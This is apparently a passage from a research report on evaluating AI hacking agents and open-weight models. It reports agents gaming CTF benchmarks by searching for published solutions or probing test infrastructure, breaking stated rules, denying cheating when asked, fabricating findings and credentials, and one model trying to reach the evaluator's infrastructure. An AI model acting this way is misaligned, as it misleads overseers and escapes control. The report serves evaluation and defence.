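How the evaluator checks the outcome also matters. A judge that reads only the report may reward persuasive writing, which has no effect on a program that runs the exploit.

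Another weakness of rewarding only the verdict is that a model can earn the full reward with a false explanation. Lu and colleagues trained an 8B model with a reward that also covered the reasoning. Their system reduced false alarms by an average of 24.79%, but it also used a new reasoning format and specially prepared data, so the reward may account for only part of the reduction.

### False findings in a real campaign

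Overstated results also cause trouble for attackers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. Some credentials it claimed to have obtained didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries.

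The attackers therefore had to check Claude's results carefully, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic gives no rate for these errors, so its account doesn't show how much newer models have improved. The errors do show why a test should check whether an attacker could use a result instead of relying on the agent's claim of success.

### What changed at curl

The maintainers of curl, an open-source program for transferring data, have seen AI-written reports go from mostly worthless to mostly useful. Project lead Daniel Stenberg writes in posts collected with *The pressure* that more than 15% of the reports to curl's bug bounty used to identify real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%. A summary of Stenberg's talk *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop* describes reports that contained invented function names and were so long that they took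 a lot of time to refute. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

*High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says that by April almost every report showed signs of AI help, and most were now very good. A daily.dev summary of the post, with the same title, puts the share of reports that were confirmed back at about 15–16%.

Curl's maintainers also checked two sets of findings from Anthropic's tools. Stenberg describes them in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) and *curl on OSS-Scanner*, which covers a November 2026 scan.

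| Scan | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

Only 11% of OSS-Scanner's claims were vulnerabilities, but 91% identified a real defect, so its typical error was to exaggerate the importance of a real bug. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) found a similar bias in every model it tested. They all overestimated the severity of vulnerabilities more often than they underestimated it.

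OSS-Scanner's reports came with reproducers, programs or inputs that demonstrate the problem. A reproducer can prove that software misbehaves without proving that an attacker would gain anything. Curl had also raised its threshold for calling a bug a vulnerability, so the 11% isn't directly comparable with earlier rates. One of the 45 reports was still completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability the report described.

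Better models probably explain some of the improvement since 2025, but ending the payments also removed an incentive to submit junk. Curl's experience can't show whether longer reasoning helped, because submitters rarely mention which model they used.

### Dreadnode's audit of solved CTFs

An agent can find a flag without solving the task. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode tested for this in *Every Model Cheats* (2026), using 22 models and 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. Each model attempted every task once with no instruction about cheating, once with an instruction to solve it legitimately, and once with a list of forbidden actions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. The agents could search the web in all three conditions.

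This produced 1,518 transcripts. The researchers excluded one set of 23 because the model had mostly stopped without doing anything, and analysed the other 1,495. An AI judge read each transcript, and a program searched for suspicious patterns that the judge had missed. The judge then reconsidered any disagreements, and a person settled those that remained.

| Instruction | Runs with attempted cheating | Flags obtained | Flags obtained in runs with cheating | Tasks solved legitimately |
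|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 41.5% | 37.1% | 26.1% |
| Solve it legitimately | 18.6% | 42.2% | 14.7% | 36.0% |
| Forbidden actions and a warning | 8.5% | 36.6% | 5.9% | 34.4% |

The fourth column is a share of the successful runs, and the others are shares of all runs. Without an instruction, agents obtained 210 flags, 78 of them in runs that involved cheating. GPT-5.4 obtained ten flags, two of them legitimately. Cheating mostly meant looking for published solutions, though some agents searched the test's own files or infrastructure.

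"Cheating" may be too strong a word for some of these runs. In the first condition, nobody had told the models not to search the web. Kouremetis and colleagues also classified searches by their apparent purpose, so the 78 would include a run in which an agent looked for a solution, found nothing useful and then solved the task itself.

The 26.1% also underestimates what the models could do. Claude Opus 4.8 solved eight tasks legitimately without an instruction to do so and 20 with one. A gap of four tasks or fewer could be due to chance, but this gap is 12, so the model could apparently solve many of the tasks on which it had taken a shortcut. Counting every cheated pass as a failure will therefore underestimate a capable model, but a weak model will score too high if all such passes are accepted.

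Instructions reduced cheating but did not stop it. Under the strictest instruction, eight models still obtained at least one flag in a run that involved cheating. Web cheating fell from 161 cases to 25, but probing of the test infrastructure rose from 15 cases to 20. In seven runs under the strictest instruction, the model referred to the rule and then broke it.

### Why earlier estimates were lower

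Kouremetis and colleagues cite two earlier audits of Cybench. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found cheating in about 0.3% of logs, and a study called Meerkat found it in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%.

The estimates use different denominators. The 37.1% and Meerkat's 3.4% are shares of successful runs, while the 0.3% is a share of all runs. As a share of all runs, the 37.1% becomes 15.4% (78 of 506), which is still about 50 times the 0.3%.

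Dreadnode attributes part of the gap to counting failed attempts to cheat. Those attempts affect the 33.0% figure but can't explain the 37.1%, which includes only successful runs. Dreadnode's broader definition of cheating is a better explanation, because Meerkat looked for confirmed use of solutions or tampering with tests, while Dreadnode also counted searches that appeared to be attempts to cheat. Instructions probably matter too, since Dreadnode's figure fell to 5.9% with the strictest one, fairly close to Meerkat's. The models, tools and tasks also differed, so the size of each effect is unknown.

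AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports how often models tried to cheat on tasks with explicit rules. Attempts ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These rates are lower bounds because AISI's automated monitor could miss cases. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand and believes that no successful cheating has inflated its published results.

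### Tracing where the flag came from

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, in which agents recovered 1,056 flags. For each run, they located where the flag first appeared and checked whether the agent had carried out a genuine attack before that point.

An observed attack supported 72.9% of the flags. For another 10.9%, a person confirmed that the agent had worked out the answer by reasoning. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. That share ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny, a small collection of CTFs, to 31.0% on Cybench.

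In Milner and colleagues' study, most unsupported flags (151) were visible in the environment without an attack, and the agent recalled or looked up only 17. Dreadnode's agents, by contrast, mostly searched the web. Blocking internet access would have helped Dreadnode but done little about the exposed flags, which require better challenges.

Agents can also take shortcuts when a target is broken. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to examine. It said the challenge was well known and gave the correct flag. In another run, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target and found a published solution. Conventional scoring would count both challenges as solved, although neither agent had attacked the target.

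Counting only flags backed by an observed attack lowered the models' scores by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points and changed their ranking. But that standard is too strict for a cryptography puzzle that an agent has solved by reasoning alone. It's also hard to apply to very easy challenges, where reading an exposed file might be the intended solution.

Milner and colleagues found no easy way to do this check. A detector that looked only at the command that revealed the flag marked 28.2% of the supported flags and 29.0% of the unsupported ones as suspicious, so it barely distinguished the two. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one run and a shortcut in another, depending on the steps before it.

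### Does more reasoning lead to more false results?

There is little direct evidence on whether more reasoning raises or lowers fabrication. Testing this directly would mean running one model on the same targets at several effort levels and counting the invented findings, which none of the studies above did. Kouremetis and colleagues found cheating in both reasoning and non-reasoning models, but those models also differ in other ways.

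Other evidence about shortcuts is mixed. In Sun and colleagues' software tests, GPT-5.6 Sol read the official fix far more often at extra-high effort than at low effort. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which o3 hacked a chess program in 88% of runs, while two chat models did so only with encouragement. They also cite a benchmark in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited flaws in its tasks 13.9% of the time and the newest Claude models never did. A model's training may therefore affect whether it takes shortcuts more than how long it reasons does. AISI reached a similar conclusion after finding no clear link between capability and cheating.

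Reasoning might reduce fabrication by leading an agent to test claims before reporting them, or increase fabrication by helping the agent explain away failed tests.

### Whether larger budgets buy false passes

A larger budget gives an agent more chances to succeed, but also more chances to find a shortcut. If a model can't solve a task legitimately but has a 3% chance per run of getting the flag some other way, it has a 46% chance of at least one false pass in 20 runs. Legitimate successes level off once the model has solved every task it can, while false passes may keep accumulating on the remaining tasks.

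In an extreme case, AISI accidentally made a task impossible. The model kept looking for a way around the problem and eventually used an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt failed but set off a security alert.

Repeated searches for vulnerabilities have a similar problem. If Heelan's rates for the smaller program held in every run, more runs would soon make finding the known flaw almost certain, but they would also keep producing false alarms.

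| Runs | Chance of finding the flaw at least once | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.3 |
| 10 | 57% | 2.8 |
| 50 | 98% | 14 |
| 100 | More than 99.9% | 28 |

Some of the false alarms would probably be duplicates, so checking them would take less work. Even so, the last 50 runs would add about 14 false alarms and almost no chance of finding anything new of that kind.

Within a single run, agents can take more actions without checking their findings any better. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) placed a program between agents and a vulnerable website to alter some of the site's responses. In one task, the program made successful attacks look like failures. The agents took a median of 14 more actions than in matching runs with unaltered responses, but no model recovered enough evidence to support a claim that the flaw existed. It was still possible to confirm the flaw,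 so the agents might have done so with more than the 40 tool calls they had. The study tested all five models only at high reasoning effort.

Neither Kouremetis and colleagues nor Milner and colleagues varied the budget, so it isn't known how quickly false passes increase with it. In Dreadnode's runs without an instruction, cheating began at a median of 42% of the way through, so a much shorter limit would have prevented some of it. An evaluator can measure the effect by plotting separate capability curves for all passes and for verified passes. If the gap widens as the budget grows, some of the extra compute is producing false passes.

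### How to check a claim

The evaluator **reproduces the exploit in a clean copy** by restoring the target to its original state and running the exploit without anything else from the agent's session. An exploit that depends on a setting the agent changed earlier will fail this test. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of people doing penetration tests with AI help, one participant tried to reproduce a reported result and couldn't. The model then corrected both the exploit and the technical details in its report. A corrected exploit needs the same test because it may also be wrong.

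A program outside the agent's control should confirm that the attack had an observable effect, for example by checking for a hidden random secret like the one in Normann and colleagues' tests. Changing the secret before replaying the exploit shows whether it merely prints a stored answer. For a flaw in real software, the evaluator can also try the exploit on the repaired version, as CyberGym does.

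The scaffold shouldn't determine whether a flag is genuine. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) found that three of 13 automated systems invented a flag on the same challenge. In a related case, a system stopped because the model's output contained text formatted like a flag, although the model didn't treat it as the answer. Comparing each submission with the real flag prevents false flags from being accepted.

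When a claim has no simple automatic test, an independent model can judge it. *Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software* (2026) gives a separate model the test and its execution log and asks whether the test triggered the flaw. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that a judge that starts from the agent's report may repeat the agent's mistakes. It's safer to show the judge the code and logs before the agent's report, and to choose a judge from a different model family than the agent's.

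When most reports are false, even a fairly accurate judge may accept more false reports than true ones. Suppose there are 50 false reports for each true one, and a judge accepts 95% of the true reports and 5% of the false ones. For each true report, it accepts an average of 0.95 true reports and 2.5 false ones, so only 28% of the reports it accepts are correct. If checking reports by running the exploit let through only one false report in 1,000, 95% of accepted reports would be correct.

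Judges also reject real flaws. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), the agent that was best at filtering out false alarms also dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities, or 22%. It rarely made this mistake with common injection flaws but dismissed more than three-quarters of the weak-cryptography cases. A person should therefore check some of the rejected reports as well as the accepted ones.

The evaluator reads the trace to find where the flag or evidence first appears, then works backwards to see how the agent got it. Asking the agent isn't a reliable substitute. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. Dreadnode's AI judge tended to miss signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so long runs also need a pattern search or a human reader.

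If there are too many transcripts to read, the evaluator can check a random sample of the successful runs. If a sample of 60 contains no false passes, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, at the 95% confidence level. When a run used a shortcut, the best response is to close the shortcut and run the task again, since the model may be able to solve the task properly.

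## Judging open-weight and distilled reasoning models

The developer of a closed model can monitor how customers use it, ban some of them, add filters or withdraw the model. None of this works on an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls this loss of control permanent, because anyone can copy the files and run them on private machines. A developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

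Whoever runs an open-weight model decides how much compute it gets, which scaffold it uses and whether to train it further. An attacker could therefore later lift any limit in the evaluator's test, so a low score with limited compute is little reassurance.

A model's refusals are not very reassuring either. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused during ten exploit-development tasks (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026).

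Running a model with public weights still costs money. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than any single graphics processor holds. Most people would have to rent the hardware, so its price limits how much compute they can use.

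Hosting the model also introduces new sources of error. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 and checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. Such checks are useful because small details can change scores. For example, leaving out the prompt that Z.ai recommends lowered scores on mathematics tests by 5–10%.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, AISI tests an open-weight model, looks for the closed model with the most similar results on the same tasks, and compares their release dates. The time between the two releases is a rough estimate of how long defenders have before a new capability becomes available without safeguards.

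| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

In July 2026, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range leaves out V4-Pro's result on The Last Ones, so it describes the best open-weight model better than open-weight models in general. CAISI used different tests and also found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to Opus 4.6's.

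Each model had five attempts at each short task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten runs of The Last Ones, with up to 100 million. The 2.5-million-token limit could have hidden part of the lag if the closed models gained more from extra tokens. But AISI found the same models comparable when it used 50 million tokens and its full set of 96 tasks.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability. GLM-5.2 came out in June, two months after Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 moved the frontier well beyond Opus 4.6. On CTF-Archive, CAISI's set of 285 difficult CTF challenges, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%, Mythos Preview 65.6% and GPT-5.5 70.5%. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

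### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. They used ExploitBench and ten runs of The Last Ones, each with up to 100 million tokens. The results come from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), except for the exact ExploitBench scores, which come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

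| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to run the attacker's code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 demonstrated an average of about five of ExploitBench's 16 capabilities per flaw, while the leading US models demonstrated about 12. Kimi often made progress but never reached the end.

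The size of the gap depends on which US models are in the average, and Shen (2026) notes in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that they are unnamed. In CAISI's report two weeks earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, both much closer to Kimi's 32.2% than the US average is. The two reports aren't perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the earlier one and 24.4% in the later. The joint assessment gives no token budget for ExploitBench, so readers can't judge whether a larger one would have helped Kimi.

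Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on The Last Ones in one of ten runs. The other nine must have averaged about 15 steps. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so 15 steps is less than half of the work. Kimi's average was close to the 16 steps of Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, which fits AISI's estimate of the lag.

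GLM-5.2 did about as well as GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on short tasks but solved none of the multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026). Kimi K3 later became the first open-weight model to solve one. Irregular's tests suggest that it kept better track of the attack than GLM-5.2, read tool output correctly and recovered from failed approaches more often. Neither model solved any task in FrontierCyber, the test on current real-world software and hardware. Irregular concludes that open-weight models now trail mainly in reliability over long runs, and less in security knowledge.

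### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Faisal (2026) gives the figures in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

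| Range | Conditions | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Antivirus on every machine; the agent starts inside the network | 3 of 10 runs | 2 of 10 runs |
| Doing Life Advanced | Patched machines; the agent starts outside with no passwords | 1 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 runs |
| Zero Energy | No planted route | 0 of 12 runs | 0 of 12 runs |

Both models used the same scaffold, with a budget of 200 million tokens per run. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but ran Kimi as released, which did not refuse any requests.

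So few runs can't show that the models are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65% for three successes in ten runs, and 3% to 56% for two. Average progress on Doing Life is better evidence because every run contributes to it. Kimi completed an average of 20 of the 23 steps, and Mythos 5 completed 19.

The tie on Zero Energy is less informative, since two models of very different ability could both score zero. GPT-6 Astra, released a month before K3.1 Pro, solved that range in all 11 of its completed runs. An open-weight model can therefore match the best closed models from June and still be far behind the best from September.

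The ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. The two Doing Life networks contained planted routes, and none of the three ranges included cloud services. AISI didn't test exploit development separately.

Each successful Kimi run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, the cost per success was about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on Doing Life Advanced. The true figures would be higher if failed runs tended to continue until they ran out of tokens.

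K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so AISI considers the lag broadly unchanged. According to Faisal, the institute expects open-weight models to reach the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027.

### Removing security material before release

Moonshot AI tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The model became better at finding and exploiting flaws as that training increased. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot traced the increase to security content in its general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would advance the overall frontier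 of cyber capability, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. The tasks involved recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with standard protections on. The agent received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run its own code on the target. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for two other open-weight models.

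| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal reversed less than 10 of the 57 points that the extra training had added. All four percentages fit a set of 21 tasks, of which the models would have solved 7, 19, 17 and 18. If the set was that small, the model solved only two fewer tasks after the removal, which could easily be chance, though the rise from 7 to 17 is much harder to explain that way.

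That rise bears on whether general reasoning training carries over to hacking. K3.1 Pro improved greatly even though Moonshot had removed the security material it could identify, so practice on coding and other tasks probably produced much of the gain. But some security content may have slipped through, and K3 may have learned from such content earlier. Z.ai's next model showed a similar pattern. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as attributing every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training on the same base model.

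Outsiders can't repeat Moonshot's comparison because neither the benchmark nor the unfiltered version is public. The scores are also hard to compare with results from other tests. Kimi K3 ran its own code on a third of Moonshot's targets but on none of ExploitBench's 41, so Moonshot's tasks may be easier, and a score of 81% on them could correspond to a much lower score on ExploitBench. The AISI ranges don't resolve this because they measured whole intrusions.

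The removal may not last, either. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), a position paper, argues that data filtering fails against adversaries who control open-weight models. These adversaries can retrain the model, and a few hundred transcripts were enough to improve the models in the CTF-Dojo experiment. Before release, a developer could measure how much extra training it takes to bring the score back up.

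Developers can also delay releasing a model's weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai used the time for safety tests with vetted security partners. A delay gives defenders some warning but doesn't change what the model can do.

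### What distillation passes on

Distillation trains a student model on transcripts that show how its teacher lays out a problem, which tools it chooses and what information it has about particular software. Normann and colleagues found that the student learns most when the transcripts include the teacher's full reasoning.

The ability to recover from mistakes is probably harder to copy, because the student's own mistakes lead to situations that the transcripts don't cover. If the developer keeps only successful runs, the transcripts also contain few examples of an approach going badly wrong.

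Suppose a teacher and its student each make a mistake on 5% of steps. The teacher recovers from 90% of its mistakes and the student from 40%, and any mistake they don't recover from ends the attack.

| | Completes 5 steps | Completes 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 98% | 85% |
| Student | 86% | 38% |

The distilled student model looks nearly as good as its teacher on the short task but far worse on the long one. An evaluator who tests a distilled model only on short CTFs could therefore overestimate how well it would handle an intrusion.

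GLM-5.2 had this profile. It did well on short tasks but completed no full scenarios. That doesn't prove it was distilled, because any model that recovers badly would show the same pattern. Researchers at the company Graphistry suggested that it was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), but the claim is unproven.

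Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has similarly alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that such training could explain why K3 did better on general benchmarks than on exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so its models' public outputs would contain few examples of advanced hacking for a student model to learn from.

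The hypothesis is plausible, but neither AISI nor CAISI tested it, and K3.1 Pro's results count somewhat against it. If K3 had mainly lacked examples of hacking, more training without the security material should have helped little, but the score on Moonshot's exploit test more than doubled.

### Distilled and small models compared with their teachers

The distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 were much weaker at hacking than the full model. Kong and colleagues tested an 8B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1-0528, an updated R1. Before they gave it any security training, it solved 7.5% of Cybench tasks with three attempts at each. In CAISI's tests, R1-0528 itself solved 35.5%. The two evaluations used different scaffolds and limits, which could account for part of the gap. The distilled model had also learned mainly from written reasoning, which gives little practice in operating a computer.

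CAISI's scores for other models of that period show that open-weight reasoning models improved quickly. CVE-Bench tests whether an agent can exploit known flaws in web applications.

| Model | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 40.0% | 50.5% |
| gpt-oss | 49.5% | 42.2% |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 73.5% | 65.6% |

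R1's score on Cybench more than doubled after one update. Larger models didn't always score higher. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss beat the much larger Kimi K2 Thinking on Cybench, although it did worse on CVE-Bench.

By 2026, a small student could come much closer to its teacher on a narrow task. In Normann and colleagues' privilege-escalation tests, the fully trained 4B student succeeded in 93.3% of runs and its teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, in 99.2%. The student did much worse on the container escape, which the researchers had left out of training. It succeeded in two of ten attempts, while the teacher must have succeeded in at least nine, because it failed only one of its 120 runs overall.

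When a test has a time limit, a small model's score can also depend on the hardware it runs on. *Pentest Tests* (2026) gives each agent 15 minutes to attack a misconfigured cluster of machines, and includes two small models running locally. On a slow computer, such a model might run out of time on a task it could otherwise solve.

### Can extra compute make up the difference?

On short tasks, a cheap open-weight model can often match a more expensive closed one by making more tool calls or using more tokens. DeepSeek v4 Flash beat Claude Opus 4.8 on Cybench under the same spending cap by making a large number of cheap tool calls. In AISI's cost figures for short tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Based on the prices of their range runs, V4-Pro used about 1.6 times as many tokens, yet Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much.

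The scaffold can matter as much as the model in such comparisons. The security company Semgrep tested how well agents find places where one user could read another's data. On a measure that combines precision with the share of flaws found, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, and two Claude Code setups scored 37% and 28%. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that Semgrep's own purpose-built system scored 53% to 61%.

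On long tasks, the value of a cheaper, weaker model depends on whether it stalls. A 100-million-token run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could buy 71 V4-Pro runs, or a single run of about 7 billion tokens. But GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until about step 11, then stalled.

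AISI notes that these curves can't show whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The difference affects whether more compute could help, since a model that loses track of its plan at random may get through on another run, while one that lacks a skill will stop at the same place each time.

Kimi K3's single success in ten runs shows that it had all the skills The Last Ones requires. If its true success rate is 10% and its runs are independent, it would need 22 runs for a 90% chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds 70% of the time, like the best closed model in the joint assessment, would need only two. But one success in ten runs is weak evidence that Kimi's true rate is 10%. If it were 1%, Kimi would need about 230 runs.

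Zero Energy is the harder case because K3.1 Pro never solved it. After 12 failures, K3.1 Pro's true success rate could be anywhere from zero to about 22%. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs there cost a median of $429, roughly ten times as much as K3.1 Pro's successful runs on the easier ranges. An evaluator could give K3.1 Pro $429 per attempt, once as a single long run and once split across several shorter ones, and record where each run stopped. If the runs got further as spending rose, the 200-million-token budget was part of the reason it failed. If they all stopped at the same point, K3.1 Pro probably needs better training more than extra compute.
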